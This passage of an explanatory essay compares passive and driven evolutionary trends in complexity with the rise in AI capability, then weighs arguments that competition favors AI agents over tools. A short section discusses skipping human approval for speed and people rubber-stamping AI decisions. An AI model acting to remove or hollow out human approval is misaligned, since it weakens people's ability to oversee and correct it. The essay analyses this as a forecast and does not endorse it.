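Vertebrae are much alike along the backbone in most fish but differ a great deal in mammals, so the most complex backbones are more complex than they used to be. To test whether individual lineages tended to become more complex, McShea measured the vertebrae of about 30 modern mammals, including squirrels, whales and camels, and compared them with those of their ancestors. The University Record's *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says* reports that most comparisons showed no significant change. In the few that did, the descendants were as likely to be simpler as more complex.

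Later researchers found more evidence of a direction. Springer Nature Communities' *Mammal backbones shine a light on the evolution of complexity* describes a test of seven hypotheses about how the mammal backbone became complex. The researchers ruled out a gradual, steady increase and found evidence of distinct steps at several places in the family tree, which they link to more active ways of life. The University of Bath's *New study shows how mammals have evolved complexity over time* describes another study, which found strong evidence of a bias toward increase, with complex lineages tending to give rise to still more complex ones. McShea's result only weakly contradicts either finding, because a sample of 30 species yields few significant changes to count, and if the increases came in a few large steps, most pairs of ancestors and descendants wouldn't show them.

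There is a similar disagreement about ammonoids, extinct relatives of squid with coiled, chambered shells. The walls between the chambers met the outer shell along lines called sutures, which became intricately folded in many later species. George Boyajian and Tim Lutz measured how convoluted the sutures were in 615 genera. According to Discover's *Onward and Upward*, the most complex sutures belonged to later ammonoids, but a descendant was as likely to be simpler than its ancestor as more complex. New genera with very simple sutures also kept appearing, so the minimum didn't rise. Both tests suggest a passive trend.

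Saunders, Work and Nikolaeva reached the opposite conclusion in *Evolution of Complexity in Paleozoic Ammonoid Sutures* (1999). They studied 588 genera from the earlier part of ammonoid history and found that descendants were more than twice as likely to be more complex than their ancestors as they were to be simpler.

The two results may differ partly because they cover different periods. In Boyajian and Lutz's data, as McShea summarizes them, average complexity rose for about the first half of ammonoid history and then declined slightly. If there was an early bias, pairs from the later half would have diluted it. The lower bound may also have contributed, since early ammonoids had simple sutures.

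Mass extinctions also complicate the comparison. The prolecanitids, an order of only 43 genera, narrowly survived the extinction at the end of the Permian and gave rise to the ammonoids of the Mesozoic, according to Saunders and Work in *Evolution of shell morphology and suture complexity in Paleozoic prolecanitids*. Later ammonoid sutures therefore evolved from whatever sutures this small group happened to have.

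By the Cretaceous, the last period in which ammonoids lived, the average complexity of their sutures had stopped rising. *Evolution of complexity and natural selection* reports on 682 sutures from 204 genera. Genera with more complex sutures lasted longer, but the average did not increase, because most of the turnover was among genera with simple sutures. Longevity is only one part of fitness. A genus that lasts two million years and founds two others leaves more descendants than one that lasts ten million years and founds one.

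Crustaceans provide better evidence of a driven rise in complexity. They have many pairs of limbs, which can be nearly identical or specialized for walking, swimming and feeding. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, measured how much the limbs on the same animal differed from each other in 66 orders and found a clear rise over time. They also matched 12 extinct groups from the Paleozoic era with recent relatives. The recent group was more complex in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the measure. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 10 or more increases in 12 pairs would occur about 2% of the time.

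Newly appearing crustaceans also tended to have more kinds of limbs than the average at the time, while those that went extinct had more repetitive limbs than average. So the bias affected both how new groups arose and which groups survived. Adamowicz and colleagues call the trend "probably driven", and their caution is reasonable because, if the Paleozoic groups all had nearly uniform limbs, they were too close to the lower bound for a fair comparison.

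Even a driven rise can end. McShea describes an earlier study by John Cisne of the limbs of free-living aquatic arthropods, the larger group that includes crustaceans. The average and maximum number of limb types rose over about the first half of the past 540 million years and then leveled off.

### Simpler skulls and larger brains

Trends can also run toward simplicity. Sidor (2001) found that the number of separate bones in the skulls and lower jaws of synapsids, the group that includes mammals and their extinct relatives, fell over about 150 million years before mammals took their modern form. From the Early Triassic to the Early Jurassic, both the maximum and the minimum fell. Early synapsids had close to the largest number of bones ever observed in the group, so unbiased change could have lowered the average by spreading away from an upper limit, but it would have left the maximum in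 place. Species that were more branching points away from the root of the family tree also had fewer bones, and this held within various subgroups.

People usually attribute the loss of skull bones to long-term selection. Sidor suggests that skulls may instead have lost bones because bones can fuse or disappear, but new ones rarely arise. This would be a transmission bias, and it would reduce the number of bones even if having fewer gave no advantage. Other researchers modeled skulls as networks of connected bones and found that the connections became more complex as the number of bones fell, so a skull with fewer bones isn't necessarily simpler in every respect.

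Brain size is closer to what people usually mean by capability. Larger animals have larger brains, so a drive toward larger bodies will also enlarge brains, and researchers have to allow for body size. Venditti, Baker and Barton did this for about 1,500 mammal species in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (2024). They found a trend toward larger brains in only three orders: primates, rodents and carnivores. The trend was by far the strongest in primates.

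This supports McShea's hypothetical case of a bias acting on primate lineages, at least for brain size, which is only a rough proxy for intelligence. It counts against a general rule for mammals, because the other orders also had to escape predators and find food, but their brains showed no consistent tendency to outgrow their bodies. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and whether more of it is worth that energy depends on how an animal lives.

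### Bacteria and parasites

None of these cases shows that life as a whole tends toward complexity. Gould's central example in *Full House* was bacteria, which were the most common form of life billions of years ago and still are. Sarah Adamowicz agrees that the crustacean trend doesn't extend to all life. In Science 2.0's *Increased complexity*, she describes bacteria as very simple and "among the most successful living things".

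The abundance of bacteria rules out a bias strong enough to make every lineage more complex, but some branches could still have had a strong bias. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011) point out in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* that selection could favor larger forms without disadvantaging the smallest, as long as fitness at one scale doesn't depend on fitness at the other. For example, a tree that outgrows its neighbors takes light from them but nothing from the bacteria on its bark.

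Parasites are a more direct challenge to the idea that selection favors complexity, because many have become simpler. Tapeworms have no gut, since they live in food that another animal has already digested. *Sacculina*, a parasitic crustacean related to barnacles, grows through a crab's body like roots and has no limbs as an adult. Adamowicz and colleagues included only free-living crustaceans in their 66 orders, so the trend they found applies to crustaceans that have to move around and feed for themselves.

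Animals that live in the dark can lose parts too. The paleontologist Yimeng Li, quoted by the University of Bath, cites blind burrowing and cave animals as cases in which natural selection reduced complexity. Selection may favor the loss of eyes because they take energy to grow and maintain. But an eye that no longer affects survival can also decay without selection against it, since most random mutations to a complex organ damage it and selection no longer removes them. Only an experiment or a comparison of genomes could show how much each process contributed.

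### Tierra and Avida

Computer programs that copy themselves with errors allow such experiments. In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a virtual computer in which short programs competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long, and random changes produced the variants. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest. Ray set no target for the programs, but when each received the same amount of processing time per turn, shorter ones could finish copying themselves sooner, and they spread.

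Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had lost the routine for copying themselves and used a neighbor's instead, since Tierra's programs could run one another's instructions but not overwrite them. The parasites depended on their hosts, so they declined when hosts became scarce. Some hosts evolved resistance, and others evolved ways to use a parasite's processing time to copy themselves. Programs that could still copy themselves unaided also shrank, in one case to 22 instructions.

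A program in Tierra could therefore leave more copies by losing an ability, even the ability to copy itself. The 45-instruction parasites were also selfish in the sense that they spread at other programs' expense, though they had no intentions. The pressure to shrink came from the rule for dividing up processing time. Ray could change that rule to give longer programs more time, which removed or reversed the advantage of being short.

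In Avida, a later system based on the same idea, researchers can reward programs for doing useful work. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how programs evolve a difficult skill, a logic function called EQU that compares two binary numbers digit by digit and reports where they match. The programs had only one built-in logic instruction and had to use it at least five times to perform EQU.

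The researchers started 50 populations with a program that could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. Programs received extra processing time for performing any of nine such functions, with more time for harder ones. Performing one of the two easiest functions doubled a program's speed, and performing the function EQU made it 32 times as fast. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations.

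In another 50 populations, the reward for EQU was the same but the eight simpler functions weren't rewarded. None of these populations evolved EQU, even though they tried more variants on average because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. A large reward for a complex ability wasn't enough when selection didn't preserve the simpler abilities that programs could build on.

However, no particular simpler function was essential, and some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they first appeared. Even with every step rewarded, 27 populations did not evolve EQU in the time available. These experiments are closer to a breeder scenario than Tierra was, because the researchers decided which functions to reward. They show that selection can build a complex ability if the environment rewards enough of the steps toward it, but they do not show how often environments do so.

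Yaeger and colleagues describe other Avida experiments, by Christoph Adami and coworkers, in which complexity always increased. Adami's group defined complexity as the amount of information that a population's genomes contain about the environment, and their programs reproduced asexually in a single, unchanging niche. This measure is high when selection keeps the same instructions in the same places throughout a population. Yaeger and colleagues suspect that it is better described as a measure of consistency or specialization. A population can become very consistent without becoming complex in any ordinary sense.

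### Switching selection off in Polyworld

Yaeger and colleagues asked how much complexity would change without selection. They used Polyworld, a simulated environment in which small neural networks control how agents see, move, eat, fight and mate. An agent's genes determine how many groups of neurons it has, how densely they connect and how fast the connections change during learning. Each population started with nearly minimal brains and could not sustain its numbers unless it evolved.

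The researchers first ran the simulation normally and recorded when every agent was born and when it died. Then they ran it again from the same starting point, with births and deaths at the same times, but chose at random which agents reproduced and which died. The population sizes matched exactly and the amount of mutation was comparable, but an agent's behavior no longer affected how many offspring it left. They made ten such pairs of runs. Each run lasted 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations.

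They measured the complexity of an agent's neural activity with a quantity called C:

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

H(X) is the entropy of the whole network, or how unpredictable its activity is, measured in bits. H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ) is the unpredictability that remains in neuron i when we know what all the others are doing. C is high only when neurons do different things but still depend on one another. Three networks show how this works. Each has three neurons, and each neuron is on half the time.

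| Activity of the three neurons | H(X) | Sum of remaining entropies | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All identical | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two independent, the third on only when exactly one of them is on | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With selection, complexity rose significantly faster than without it for the first 4,000 steps, then leveled off. By about step 7,000 the random runs had overtaken the selected ones, and from about step 8,000 to the end they were significantly more complex. The averages settled at about 0.275 with selection and 0.33 without it. The exact timing is uncertain because there were only ten pairs and the threshold for significance was rather lenient, but the gap lasted for more than two-thirds of the experiment.

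Brains grew more complex even in the random runs, where the selection term of the Price equation was zero apart from chance and all of the increase came from copying. The first genomes coded for nearly the simplest possible brains, so random mutations made brains more complex on average. The increase stopped when about half the bits in the genome were on and half were off, because further mutations then tended to cancel out. An observer who saw only these runs might have wrongly inferred a drive toward complex brains.

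The selected populations settled below that level, so mutation was probably still pushing their complexity up while selection pushed it down. Yaeger and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a "good enough" solution for their simple world. Once a population had one, most changes to its agents' brains were harmful, and selection preserved the brains it already had.

They conclude that at the scale of a single species the evolution of complexity is entirely driven, though not always in the same direction. This uses "driven" more broadly than McShea does. When selection holds a trait steady, there is no bias toward change and so no driven trend in his sense. They also suggest that Gould, who considered the trend toward complexity passive, and Richard Dawkins, who considered it driven, may both have been right at different scales.

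In preliminary experiments, the researchers also selected agents directly for high C. Complexity reached about 0.9, roughly three times the level in the other runs, so it could have risen much further in those runs. But the high-scoring agents spent their time spinning around, which would have been of little use if they had needed to find food and mates.

### When selection stops pushing

Extrapolating the early rise in brain complexity over Polyworld's first 4,000 steps would have predicted far more complex brains than the agents ever evolved. The first agents were so simple that their populations would have died out without improvement, so selection was strong at first. Stanley's explanation of Cope's rule follows the same logic. Alroy's small mammals may already have been at their best size, which would explain why they had almost no tendency to evolve larger bodies.

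A plateau isn't necessarily permanent, though. In three of the ten selected runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a new or improved behavior had appeared and spread. Yaeger and colleagues expected richer environments, with more niches and more interaction among agents, to produce more complex brains too, but had not yet tested this.

For AI systems, what counts as good enough depends on the task and on who decides which systems to copy. A company that needs its invoices sorted has little reason to adopt a better model once the current one makes almost no mistakes, and it may well switch to a cheaper one. A trading firm may never reach that point, because its rivals keep improving too. If the same models do both jobs, demand from traders could keep making the models better at sorting invoices, even though nobody is choosing them for that skill any more.

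## Is the rise in AI capability a driven trend?

People often expect competition to make AI systems more capable. They reason that customers choose the system that does their work best, which gives its developer more money to spend on the computing power and researchers needed to build a better one. Rivals have to keep up or lose their customers. After enough rounds, every system still on the market should be much better than its ancestors.

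Each step in this argument can fail. Customers may not be able to tell which system is better, or they may settle for a cheaper one that is good enough. Investors can fund a company for years before it has many customers. Rivals can often copy an advance for much less than it cost to develop. A company with no rivals might also improve its products, so a rise in capability isn't enough to show that competition caused it.

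Still, the argument can be tested. If competition pushes on every developer that wants to stay in business, capability should rise in most lineages, not only at the top. A trend is called driven when it has this pattern. No one appears to have published a formal test of this on AI models, but public scores allow rough, illustrative calculations.

### Which systems should we count?

"AI capability" can refer to the best system at each date, to all the systems developers release, or to the systems people use, weighted by use. These measures can move in different directions. For example, a company might set a capability record with a model so expensive that almost nobody uses it, while most of its customers move to a cheaper, weaker one.

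Most charts of AI progress show only the best system. The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies the index to 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. But these rates depend only on the 17 models that scored higher than every earlier model, and the other 132 don't affect the trend line.

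If developers had drawn every model at random from the same fixed range of quality, the nth model would have had a 1/n chance of being the best so far, and we would expect 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/149, or about 5.6, records in 149 releases. There were 17, so the range has almost certainly not stayed fixed. But diffusion alone could easily produce 17 records. An unbiased random walk with n observations sets about 2√(n/π) records on average, which for 149 observations is about 14, with a standard deviation of about 10. Releases by dozens of companies aren't steps in a single walk, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a rising record is weak evidence of a general push upward.

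Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) partly addresses this by repeating its analysis with the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. Its general conclusions held up, which makes the acceleration more believable. But these three developers are among the best funded in the world, and their flagship models are a small share of all models released.

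### Do weak models persist?

Anyone can still download OPT-1.3B, a small language model from 2022 that has the lowest score in Epoch's data. Models with public weights can remain available indefinitely, so the minimum score among all available open models can hardly rise. It is more useful to compare new models from year to year.

| Released | Models | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
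| Dec. 2021–2022 | 9 | 50.3 | 109.0 | 118.6 |
| 2023 | 35 | 51.7 | 102.2 | 125.8 |
| 2024 | 50 | 83.6 | 122.4 | 142.3 |
| 2025 | 55 | 129.8 | 141.7 | 154.0 |

In 2023 the record rose by 7 points while the median fell by about the same amount. Many groups had begun to release small open models that people could run on their own machines, and these added scores below the leaders'. Then the whole distribution moved up, and the weakest model from 2025 scored higher than the best one from 2023. Taken at face value, that would be overwhelming evidence of a driven trend.

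But part of the jump comes from which models people test. Epoch generally included a model only if it had scores on at least four tests, and researchers have little reason to run difficult tests on tiny models. The 2024 data include a version of Google's open Gemma model with 2 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which scored 89.8. The 2025 data include only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, although Google released versions with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters at the same time. The lowest scores are also very uncertain. The confidence interval for OPT-1.3B runs from 10 to 119, and the top of that range is level with the best model of its year.

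The cheapest models that companies keep updating offer a fairer test, because testers have followed them throughout. Anthropic's Haiku line rose from 116.2 in March 2024 to 127.3 that October and 140.5 a year later. OpenAI's smallest model, nano, rose from 130.5 to 139.8 between April and August 2025. The newer nano outscored GPT-4.5, a large and expensive model that OpenAI had released that February. So the minimum has risen among the models that major companies sell, even if it hasn't among all the models people can download.

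### Successive releases

Comparing each model with its successor in the same line is a more direct test. Epoch AI's data allow 43 such comparisons for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with large and small models in separate lines.

| Developer | Successor scored higher | Successor scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 1 |
| Google | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 38 | 5 |

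The five decreases are all fairly small. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.5 points below GPT-3.5, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 4 points below the March version, and Claude 2.1 scored slightly below Claude 2. The other two were updates to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of the increases are also too small to trust, such as the quarter-point increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. If we keep only changes of at least 3 points, 28 of the remaining 29 are increases.

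If successors were equally likely to be better or worse, a result as lopsided as 38 to 5 would happen about once in eight million tries. That figure overstates the evidence, because a new training method can improve all of a company's lines at once, so the comparisons aren't independent. The bias is also large compared with the noise, with an average change of 5.1 points and a standard deviation of 4.8. By the rule T = σ²/μ², the bias matches the noise after about one release. For the fossil mammals in Alroy's data, that would have taken around 75 steps.

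Evidence from 2026 points the same way. Amazon (2026) compared models on a set of private software tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 40.8% and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8%. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, also reports that skills relevant to AI research are improving rapidly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are getting harder to measure.

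OpenAI has published results for 13 of its models on one fixed collection of its own code, which makes them easier to compare than scores from changing sets of tests. The results measure each model's error in predicting the next piece of text after pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns from large amounts of text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that progress on broader measures of capability has not sped up as much.

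All of these comparisons mostly leave out failures, because companies have little reason to release a new version that performs worse than the old one. Suppose a company makes five candidates, each equally likely to be better or worse than the current model, and releases the best. The successor will be an improvement 31 times in 32. Choosing among candidates would therefore produce a driven trend in the released models, even though the changes themselves had no upward bias.

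### Smaller and more specialized descendants

The count also leaves out many models that are weaker by design. Companies often release smaller, cheaper versions of their main models, which they can make by distillation. Epoch's data include 17 such siblings from the same three companies, and 16 of them scored lower than the main model of the same version. (The exception is OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored slightly higher than o1-preview.)

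If we count every sibling as a descendant of the larger model, there are 39 increases and 21 decreases, and the share of increases falls from 88% to 65%. This probably counts too many siblings as descendants, because companies rarely disclose how they made their small models, and a few came out before the larger model they would supposedly descend from. Still, the result depends heavily on what counts as a descendant. In each generation, companies release weaker models alongside the main one, and nearly every model's successor in the next generation is more capable.

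Open models have even more descendants of this kind. Of the 18 direct children of the IBM model in Laufer and colleagues' data, 13 were quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Quantization usually lowers accuracy slightly. Quantized models seldom have descendants, so most of these small decreases are not passed on.

Quantized models also account for few downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that they make up only 4% of Hugging Face downloads, compared with 21% for models fine-tuned on labeled examples and 16% for models that developers had pretrained further.

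Fine-tuned models are harder to classify because they may improve at one thing and get worse at others. Laufer and colleagues found that child models are usually listed with fewer languages than their parents. In 23% of parent-child pairs, the child has a different main task, and about 95% of these changes fit a single ordering that runs broadly from feature extraction, through translation and text generation, to classification. A model fine-tuned to sort customer reviews may do that better than its parent but no longer write a decent letter. Whether it has become more capable depends on whether it is judged on reviews or on a broad range of tasks.

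These findings come from tags rather than tests, but the dataset records about 191,000 links between fine-tuned models and their parents. If someone ran the same broad set of tests on a few hundred randomly chosen pairs, we would know far more about whether capability tends to rise in open lineages.

### Does the rise extend across families?

We can also look for a bias within each family by comparing how its minimum and maximum changed, as Jablonski did with molluscs. Five developers have at least two models in Epoch's data for each of 2024 and 2025.

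| Developer | Lowest, 2024 | Lowest, 2025 | Highest, 2024 | Highest, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 127.0 | 130.5 | 142.3 | 152.0 |
| Anthropic | 116.2 | 140.5 | 134.1 | 149.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 89.8 | 130.7 | 132.3 | 154.0 |
| Alibaba | 100.4 | 130.8 | 129.3 | 145.3 |
| Meta | 115.5 | 129.8 | 127.7 | 132.7 |

The minimum and maximum scores both rose in all five families, whereas in the molluscs this happened in fewer than a third of lineages. The missing small models exaggerate the rise in the minimum for Google, Alibaba and Meta, but they don't affect the maximum. Google's best score rose by almost 22 points and Meta's by 5. The five families are not independent, since AI companies read the same papers, hire one another's researchers and buy similar chips.

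The subclade test, which relies on skewness, doesn't work here because the models from 2025 have no long upper tail. Their median is 141.7, with the weakest model about 12 points below it and the strongest about 12 points above.

Even if there were a long tail, it might only reflect the choice of scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. For example, METR's time horizon for a model is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch's page lists this figure for 33 models, with a median of 30 minutes, a minimum of about 2 seconds and a maximum of 289 minutes. In minutes, the distribution has a long upper tail, but if we take logarithms, as researchers usually do with this measure, the long tail is at the bottom. A test based on skewness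 could therefore give opposite answers for the same models.

Counting increases and decreases avoids this difficulty, since it only requires us to know which of two models is better. The estimates of the average change and yearly progress depend on the scale, so we should be less confident in them.

### What people use

Companies evidently don't expect weak, cheap systems to disappear from the market soon, as they would if better systems always won. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models, which it presented as different levels of price and performance. Latent Space lists the most capable, Sol, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The cheapest, Luna, costs a fifth as much. The middle model, Terra, offers roughly the capability of the older GPT-5.5 for half the price of Sol.

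Amazon has also competed on price with models that aren't the best. According to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*, one set of tests cost about $662 to run on Amazon's Nova 2.0 Pro and $1,201 on Google's stronger Gemini 3 Pro. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open model for writing software and carrying out long office tasks. On Amazon's private software tasks, Ergo succeeded 65.4% of the time and Opus 5.5 85.3%, but Ergo costs about a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

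Customers might prefer the weaker model if its failures cost them little. Amazon puts Ergo's cost at $1.41 per task, so Opus would cost about $14. If each failure costs the customer another F dollars, perhaps because an engineer has to find and fix the mistake, the expected cost of a task in dollars is 1.41 + 0.346F with Ergo and 14.10 + 0.147F with Opus. The two are equal when F is about 64. By this rough calculation, Ergo is the better choice for a customer who can spot and discard bad answers for less than $64 each, and Opus is better when failures cost more.

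Selection between these models can therefore favor either one, depending on the task and how much mistakes matter. On much longer tasks, Ergo succeeded 20.5% of the time and Opus 60.1%, but Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus on DeepSWE, a public coding test. Ergo's release shows that Amazon expects a market for it, but Ergo has been out for only a few days, so it is too early to tell whether it has found one.

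Ergo is weak by current standards, but on the same private tasks it beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the previous generation of leading closed models. A customer who switches from last year's best model to a cheaper one from this year may therefore save money and get better results.

Weighting models by use requires usage data, which companies seldom publish. Suppose that 80% of a company's customers use OpenAI's o3 (146.8 in Epoch's data) and 20% use GPT-4.1 nano (130.5). Then GPT-5 (150.0) replaces o3, GPT-5 nano (139.8) replaces the older nano, and the shares reverse because many customers find the new nano good enough. The average score, weighted by use, falls from 143.5 to 141.8, even though each new model scores higher than the one it replaced. In terms of the Price equation, selection, here the customers' shift to nano, lowered the average by 9.8 points, and engineers' improvements raised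 it by 8.1. Unlike the scores, the shares are invented, and different shares could easily make the average rise.

The best public substitute for data on use is download counts for open models, and the most capable models aren't the most downloaded. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was a narrow classifier that detects explicit images. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since a program that fetches a model every time it starts may be counted many times. They also leave out services such as ChatGPT, which run on the company's own computers. But a website that screens millions of pictures doesn't need a model that can prove theorems, and will usually prefer one that is fast and cheap to run.

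### Where does the improvement come from?

Even in the product lines where the trend looks driven, customers' choices between finished models may have contributed little. A new version of Claude scores higher because its developers changed how they trained it, not because people copied the better copies of the old version. The Price equation counts this change as transmission rather than selection.

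In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pretraining results of the company's models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that these results don't reflect the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results. But according to Radar Digital, they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, so most of the improvement must have come from later training.

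Radar Digital also reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms for this efficiency. A company can use better algorithms in every model line it maintains, which would explain why its small models improve along with its large ones.

Finding better algorithms also involves selection, but inside the company. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers might test a hundred changes to a training method and keep three. This is selection if we treat the ideas as the population. We can also correctly treat released models as the population, in which case the testing all happens between parent and offspring, and the Price equation assigns the improvement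 to transmission.

The closest thing to a formal evolutionary test is Spiro (2026), *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, which collected published experiments in which researchers removed or altered parts of an AI system to see what they contributed. In the 568 cases where they removed a whole component, the system got worse 68% of the time, stayed about the same 19% of the time and improved 13% of the time. In organisms, between 1% and 6% of mutations are beneficial. Spiro attributes the higher share in AI to engineers searching in a chosen direction, whereas mutation is undirected.

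That explanation is plausible, but the figure is weakly supported. The 140 experiments that Spiro selected by hand all removed a component, and none improved the system. All the removals that improved a system came from the 795 experiments that a language model extracted from papers. Removing a part from a finished design is also very different from inventing a new one. A system can get worse every time someone removes a part and still improve with every redesign, so these results can't show whether AI lineages tend to rise in capability.

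Competition could still be the reason engineers try so hard. If a company spends more on research because it fears losing customers, competition raises capability through transmission, without customers having to choose among finished models. Tadepalli uses a simple model to describe how spending turns into progress:

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the amount of research labor, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling computing power alone multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37, while doubling both inputs doubles it. In this model, a company that wins more revenue can improve faster, as the competition argument says, but so can one with generous investors or a government contract. Progress can also speed up further progress, because better AI systems add to the research labor. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration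 in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that the company would also have expanded its computing power to match.

If engineers' aims drive the trend, progress should be fastest in the skills they work on, and Epoch AI has some evidence that it is. Progress sped up on three of the four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, all of which rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these skills, partly because a computer can check the answers and reward the correct ones during training. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't concentrated on such restricted conditions, though there was also only about a year of earlier data to compare against. Customers who need a skill that is hard to check automatically may therefore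 see much slower improvement, even if companies compete hard.

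## Does competition favor AI agents over tools?

In debates about AI, a tool is a system that answers when someone asks and leaves any action to that person. An agent pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, seems to have introduced the idea of "tool AI" in 2011. He gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. A self-driving car can make the same calculation, but then it drives the route.

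Many systems fall between tools and agents. *AGI isn't just a technology* gives the example of a chess program with limited agency, which can choose its own moves for a whole game but can't do anything else. A system becomes more agentic as it takes more steps between approvals and can do a wider range of things.

The same language model can serve as a tool in a chat window or, with added software that lets it run commands, as an agent. A company can therefore make a model more agentic without retraining it, and the added software can spread between companies separately from the model.

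### Gwern's case for agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favor agents because human approval slows a system down. Suppose an AI works on a job for 54 minutes and a person then takes 6 minutes to approve the result. Skipping the approval would save only 10% of the time. If a new AI works ten times as fast, the job takes 11.4 minutes, and skipping the approval would save more than half of that.

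People may also have less to contribute as AI improves. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, were increasingly deciding games. People now help mainly by preparing openings.

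Gwern adds that customers want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, usually wants to get there and would rather not drive. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the same commercial reason why AI companies are trying to build agents. If companies respond by making every new model more agentic, much of the trend will come from transmission bias, even though competition for customers motivates the changes.

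Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an AI that chooses its own training examples, experiments and amount of computation can learn more from the same resources. Similarly, a medical trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop much sooner than one with a fixed number of patients. Gwern argues that because an agent can always decline to act, it can match any tool and do better wherever actions help, provided it has enough data to learn when they don't.

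But an agent that performs as well as a tool may cost more. If a simple spam filter and an agent catch the same messages, a company has no reason to pay extra for the agent. A product developed by an agent also doesn't have to be an agent. An AI could choose the examples and run the experiments needed to build a better spam filter, and the filter would still only label messages.

Some of Gwern's examples count as agency only in a very loose sense. One is attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Ordinary chatbots use attention too, so its success is no reason to expect agents to replace them.

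### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues that there is surprisingly little practical incentive to build general, self-directed agents. Customers value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service requires every skill. A collection of specialized systems could provide all of these services, including the service of developing new ones. Developers could also test each system separately and have rival systems check one another's work.

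Drexler and Gwern disagree less than this suggests, because Drexler counts agents with stable, limited tasks as services. An AI that spends a week repairing a company's software with little supervision is highly agentic, but it can still be a service in this sense. They mainly disagree about whether competition also favors agents with broad, open-ended goals, such as running the whole company for profit.

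Drexler agrees that competition will push people to hand quick decisions over to AI, such as those in missile defense and financial trading. Strategic decisions leave more time, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could instead give a person several excellent options to choose from. People can also approve a plan that covers many quick actions. If the six-minute approval in the earlier example covered a hundred jobs, it would add less than four seconds to each.

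This works only if the person understands the plan well enough to reject a bad one. Gwern points out that people who rely on AI lose skill and may end up approving whatever it suggests. Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority anyway, because they would gain little by giving it up and face growing risk. That is more plausible for a general with weeks to plan than for a manager who has to approve 500 purchases in a morning.

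Drexler also argues that selection will keep systems focused on their tasks, since anything else they do wastes resources. This is a good reason to expect a translation program to stick to translating. It is less reassuring for an agent told to make as much money as possible, because almost anything might help with that task. Drexler accepts that people may well build such agents and that they would be particularly difficult to handle. (Whether they would also become selfish is a separate question.)

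### How long a task can agents finish?

The best-known evidence that AI systems are becoming better agents is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

| Model | Date of estimate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
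| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
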